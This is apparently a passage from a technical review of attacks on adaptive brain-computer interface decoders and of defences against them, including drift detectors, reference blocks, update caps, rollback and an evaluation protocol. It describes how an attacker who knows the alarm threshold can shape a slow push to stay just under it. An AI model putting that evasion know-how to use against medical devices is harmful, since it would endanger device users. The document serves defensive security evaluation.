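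Bagley and colleagues warn in their July 2026 review that engineers may mistake drift caused by an attacker for natural variation, and state that existing drift detectors can't distinguish the two. They cite two sources in this passage, one of which is a 2006 paper on adaptive classification by Shenoy and colleagues. They cite that paper for natural changes in the signal, not for how well detectors perform.

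In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) say that existing detectors can't separate real drift from adversarial drift. They base this mainly on how the detectors work. The Page-Hinkley test, for example, adds up differences between current and past accuracy until the total crosses a threshold, while ADWIN compares the averages of older and newer data. Both measure how much the data have changed but cannot identify the cause.

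Korycki and Krawczyk then built their own detector, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and gives less weight to suspicious examples. They compared it with five existing detectors on 12 data streams, six of them artificial and the rest from areas such as particle physics and network security. They mislabelled 5 to 25 per cent of the examples in one experiment and inserted between 10 and 100 blocks of false data in another. The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams in both experiments. The size of its advantage is unclear, because they define their robustness score as a loss but treat higher values as better.

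These experiments only partially support the review's claim. None of the streams contained neural signals, and no attack slowly shifted every example. The scores also measured how well a classifier performed when paired with each detector, not whether the detector identified the cause of a change. The new detector's success is slight evidence against the claim that no existing detector can help. But its design assumes that an attacker usually corrupts only a small share of the data, and an attacker who shifts every movement by a tiny amount corrupts all of it.

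There is a better argument for the claim, at least in the worst case. If an attacker can produce data with exactly the same statistics as natural drift, any detector that sees only those data must satisfy

$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{attack})=P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{natural drift})$$

Catching more attacks then means raising more false alarms. Real attackers may not be able to imitate drift this well. T5's drift did not move steadily in one direction, so a shift that never changes direction might look suspicious. But evaluators shouldn't assume that an attacker's shift will keep to one direction.

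### A slow shift in the two-learner model

The earlier two-learner model, with the same settings ($a=0.98$, $b=0.2$ and $c=0.05$), shows how little the user might see if the attacker's push instead grows by 0.02 mm with every movement ($p_n=0.02n$).

To keep up with the push, the decoder's correction has to grow by 0.02 mm per movement. It grows by $c$ times the visible error, so in the long run

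$$e_\infty=\frac{0.02}{c}=0.4\text{ mm}$$

The error approaches this value from below, reaching 0.17 mm after 100 movements and 0.35 mm after 500, when the push has reached 10 mm. By then the decoder has compensated for 6.3 mm of the push and the user for 3.4 mm. At four seconds per movement, this takes 33 minutes. An alarm set to trigger at an average visible error of 1 mm never goes off during this time. If the attacker then stops suddenly, the next movement misses by 9.7 mm.

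The decoder's own correction is a much better warning because it adds up all the small errors. Suppose each error also varies at random by 2 mm and both learners respond to that variation. The decoder's correction would then vary by only about 0.17 mm around its expected value. An alarm set at 0.5 mm, about three times that variation, would go off after about 90 movements, when the push is still below 2 mm. Comparing the current decoder with a stored one is therefore a simple cumulative change detector.

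But 0.5 mm of natural drift would set off the same alarm. Engineers also need a way to find out what caused the change.

### Reference blocks and trusted data

One way is to run a reference block, a short series of movements to known targets during which the decoder doesn't update. The recorded signals, the cursor on the screen and the list of targets must all be sent over a route that the attacker can't alter.

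Natural drift is still present in a reference block because it comes from the brain and the electrodes, but the attacker's push is absent. The table shows the error on the first movement of a block that begins after 500 movements of the slow shift. Negative errors point opposite to the shift.

| Decoder used in the block | Attacker caused the shift | Natural drift caused the shift |
|---|---|---|
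| Current decoder | −9.7 mm | 0.3 mm |
| Stored decoder | −3.4 mm | 6.6 mm |

With the current decoder, the user performs well in the block if the drift is natural and badly if an attacker caused it. If 4 mm of the shift were natural and 6 mm came from an attacker, the error would fall in between, at about −5.7 mm. The user starts to relearn as soon as the block begins, so the earliest movements are the most informative. Under a pure attack, the first five errors average −6.4 mm. With 2 mm of random variation per movement, that average has a standard error of about 0.9 mm, so five movements should be enough to distinguish a pure attack from natural drift.

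An attacker who notices the block can't avoid detection by pausing the push, because pausing produces the same error. To hide, the attacker would also need access to the trusted route. Five extra movements in every 500 add only 1 per cent to the user's work, but they interrupt what the user is doing. An attacker can also do a lot in the 33 minutes between blocks.

Bagley and colleagues recommend tracking where training data come from and using cryptographic checks to show that nobody has altered them. These checks could prevent an attacker from swapping labels or inserting false recordings during recalibration, but they can't show that the data were right to begin with. The review describes an attack in which interference entered an EEG recording before the device digitised it, so a signature added later would have certified the false signal. False feedback can also mislead the user, so the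 software has to authenticate the displayed cursor and the inferred target as well as the neural data.

Authentication also adds hardware and key management to the device, and a missing or damaged signature could block a recalibration that the user needs.

### Limits on updates

Engineers can also cap how much the decoder changes in each update. The next table shows the same slow shift after 500 movements under three rules.

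| Decoder updates | Visible error | Decoder's correction | User's compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.35 mm | 6.3 mm | 3.4 mm |
| At most 0.01 mm per movement | 0.53 mm | 4.6 mm | 4.9 mm |
| None | 0.99 mm | 0 mm | 9.0 mm |

The cap protects the decoder, but the user takes over most of the correction that the decoder no longer makes. Even with no updates, the visible error stays just below the 1 mm alarm threshold because the user learns to compensate for the shift. The same thing happens under natural drift, so a strict cap makes the user work harder even when there is no attack. It would be a poor choice for someone like T5, whose signals can drift quickly.

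A cap on the total change since the last reference block may be more useful. If the decoder can move by at most 2 mm before a block confirms the change, an attacker can't build a larger error into it, however long they take. The user could still learn to compensate for errors within the cap, and rapid natural drift would require more frequent reference blocks.

### Rollback and the user's learning

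If a reference block suggests an attack, engineers can restore a stored decoder. In the example, restoring it removes the decoder's 6.3 mm correction at once, but the user's 3.4 mm of compensation remains. If the attack has stopped, the first movement with the restored decoder misses by 3.4 mm, and the error takes five movements to fall below 1 mm.

Engineers should stop the perturbation before they restore the decoder. If they restore it while the attacker's push is still at 10 mm, the visible error jumps from 0.35 to 6.6 mm. They should also pause recalibration until the user has recovered, because otherwise the decoder learns from the user's after-effect. In the model, it picks up a false correction of about 0.6 mm in the other direction, which takes hundreds of movements to fade.

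How much rollback can repair depends heavily on the user. The table below gives results for three simulated users under the original slow shift, with no cap on updates.

| User | Visible error after 500 movements | Decoder's correction | Error left after rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original learner ($a=0.98$, $b=0.2$) | 0.35 mm | 6.3 mm | 3.4 mm |
| Remembers better ($a=0.995$, $b=0.2$) | 0.20 mm | 3.6 mm | 6.2 mm |
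| Never learns ($b=0$) | 0.40 mm | 9.6 mm | 0 mm |

Rollback works perfectly for the user who never learns. The user with the best memory has the smallest error during the attack but the largest after rollback. A test that checked only whether the decoder had returned to its stored parameters would show complete recovery in all three cases.

Stored decoders also go out of date, as T5's did, and restoring one removes legitimate corrections along with the attacker's changes. The device should therefore keep several dated versions and record which passed a reference block. If the attack began before the oldest version was saved, none of the stored versions would be clean.

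Ma and colleagues tested software meant to keep an old decoder usable by learning to transform each new day's signals so that they resemble those from the day the decoder was fitted. The software uses two neural networks that the paper calls adversarial because they train against each other, though no attacker is involved. One day after fitting, the best version explained only 2 percentage points less of the variation in movement or muscle activity than a decoder refitted that day, but the gap grew over time.

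This could make rollback more practical, because the user would not have to learn a new decoder or set aside time for calibration. But the tests used recorded data, so they don't show how a user would respond. The transformation would also need trusted data, because it learns from each new day's signals and could absorb an attacker's shift just as a recalibrated decoder does.

### Stopping the device and listening to the user

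A safe stop switches the device to a state in which a wrong command can do little harm. A wheelchair can halt, and a robotic arm can hold its position if it isn't pressing on anyone. For a speller, a slower fallback, such as a simple decoder with fixed parameters, would usually be better than no output.

An attacker can deprive the user of the device simply by setting off a sensitive alarm repeatedly, since each alarm stops the device. Korycki and Krawczyk similarly note that injected drift can force an adaptive system into needless updates that reduce its accuracy and waste its resources.

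Users can report problems that the software misses, such as unusual effort or a cursor that feels wrong. Their reports may help less against a slow shift, since few people would notice an error of 0.35 mm. Reports of extra effort could still help, because the user in the example is pushing 3.4 mm against the attacker. A device should let users report problems at any time, preferably without using the decoder, which may be under attack.

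The brain's response to an error could provide a more automatic signal. The closest evidence is in *Reinforcement Learning Based Fast Self-Recalibrating Decoder for Intracortical Brain–Machine Interface* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2020). The decoder chose among three reaches or three grasps and learned only from whether each choice was right. On recordings from two monkeys, it was about 20 per cent more accurate than a decoder without retraining, and it also beat daily retraining. In these tests, the feedback came from software that had the correct answers. The paper cites earlier studies that found information about reward in neural activity, including in the motor cortex, so a decoder might eventually get this feedback from the brain.

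Using an error response as a defence would be harder. If the response is recorded from the electrodes the attacker is perturbing, the attacker can corrupt it too. The earlier backdoor attack on a network that recognises error responses shows that this is realistic. A shift that causes hardly any visible error may also fail to evoke an error response.

The decoder in this study also skips an update if it chose correctly with a probability above 90 per cent. The team introduced this rule to prevent overfitting, but it might also give an attacker fewer chances to change the decoder. Nobody appears to have tested whether it does.

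### An evaluation procedure

A defence can look strong because the attacker in the test knows nothing about it. The slow shift took 500 movements to reach 10 mm, but that attacker was not trying to use all of the error that the 1 mm alarm allows. An attacker who knows the threshold can start with a push of just under 1 mm, then increase it only as fast as the user and decoder absorb it. The visible error stays just below the threshold, and the push reaches 10 mm after about 50 movements. At that point the user has absorbed 6.4 mm and the decoder only 2.6 mm, so rollback is much less effective than against the slower attack.

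An alarm on the decoder's correction would catch this attacker quickly. It would miss the alternating push from the previous section, which causes visible errors of about 11.4 mm but leaves the decoder within 0.3 mm of its starting point. An alarm on the size of the visible error easily catches that push, so the two alarms work better together. An attacker who faces both would need a different sequence, and evaluators have to search for it.

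A full evaluation could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the defence completely, including its thresholds and what happens after an alarm, before searching for attacks.
2. Run it without an attacker, under drift measured over many days in real recordings. Record the false alarms and compare normal performance with that of the undefended device. Khajehnejad and colleagues argue that evaluations of speech interfaces should include the burden of calibration and robustness across sessions, and both are likely to change when engineers add a defence.
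3. Give the attacker full knowledge of the defence and optimise the attack again. Repeat this for every defence and combination of defences, with separate searches for large errors, lasting after-effects and forced stops.
4. Check that the search is strong enough. More computing time shouldn't find a much worse attack, and neither should attacks borrowed from the undefended device or from other defences.
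5. Measure the harm before detection, using the device's true position as well as the error that the user sees. If no alarm goes off, the harm from the whole attack counts.
6. Run the recovery procedure until both the decoder and the user have returned to their starting levels, and report the two times separately.
7. Repeat the evaluation with every user model that fits the available data, including users who never learn, who retain compensation for a long time or who quit.

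Evaluators should compare defences at the same false-alarm rate, because lowering a detection threshold nearly always catches attacks sooner. They should report that rate in units that matter to the user, such as interruptions per day. One false alarm per 1,000 movements means three interruptions a day for someone who makes 3,000 movements in that time.

### What a report on a defence should state

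- What the attacker can alter, by how much and for how long, and what the attacker knows about the defence.
- How the decoder recalibrates, and which data and feedback the defence assumes are trustworthy.
- Which user models the evaluators tried, and what evidence supports their parameters.
- Normal performance and false alarms under natural drift, with the source of the drift data.
- How the evaluators optimised the attack again for this defence, and how they checked the strength of the search.
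- The worst harm before detection for each user model, including attacks that went undetected.
- Recovery times for the device and for the user, and any compensation that remained after rollback.
- Which results come from recordings, which from simulation and which from people.
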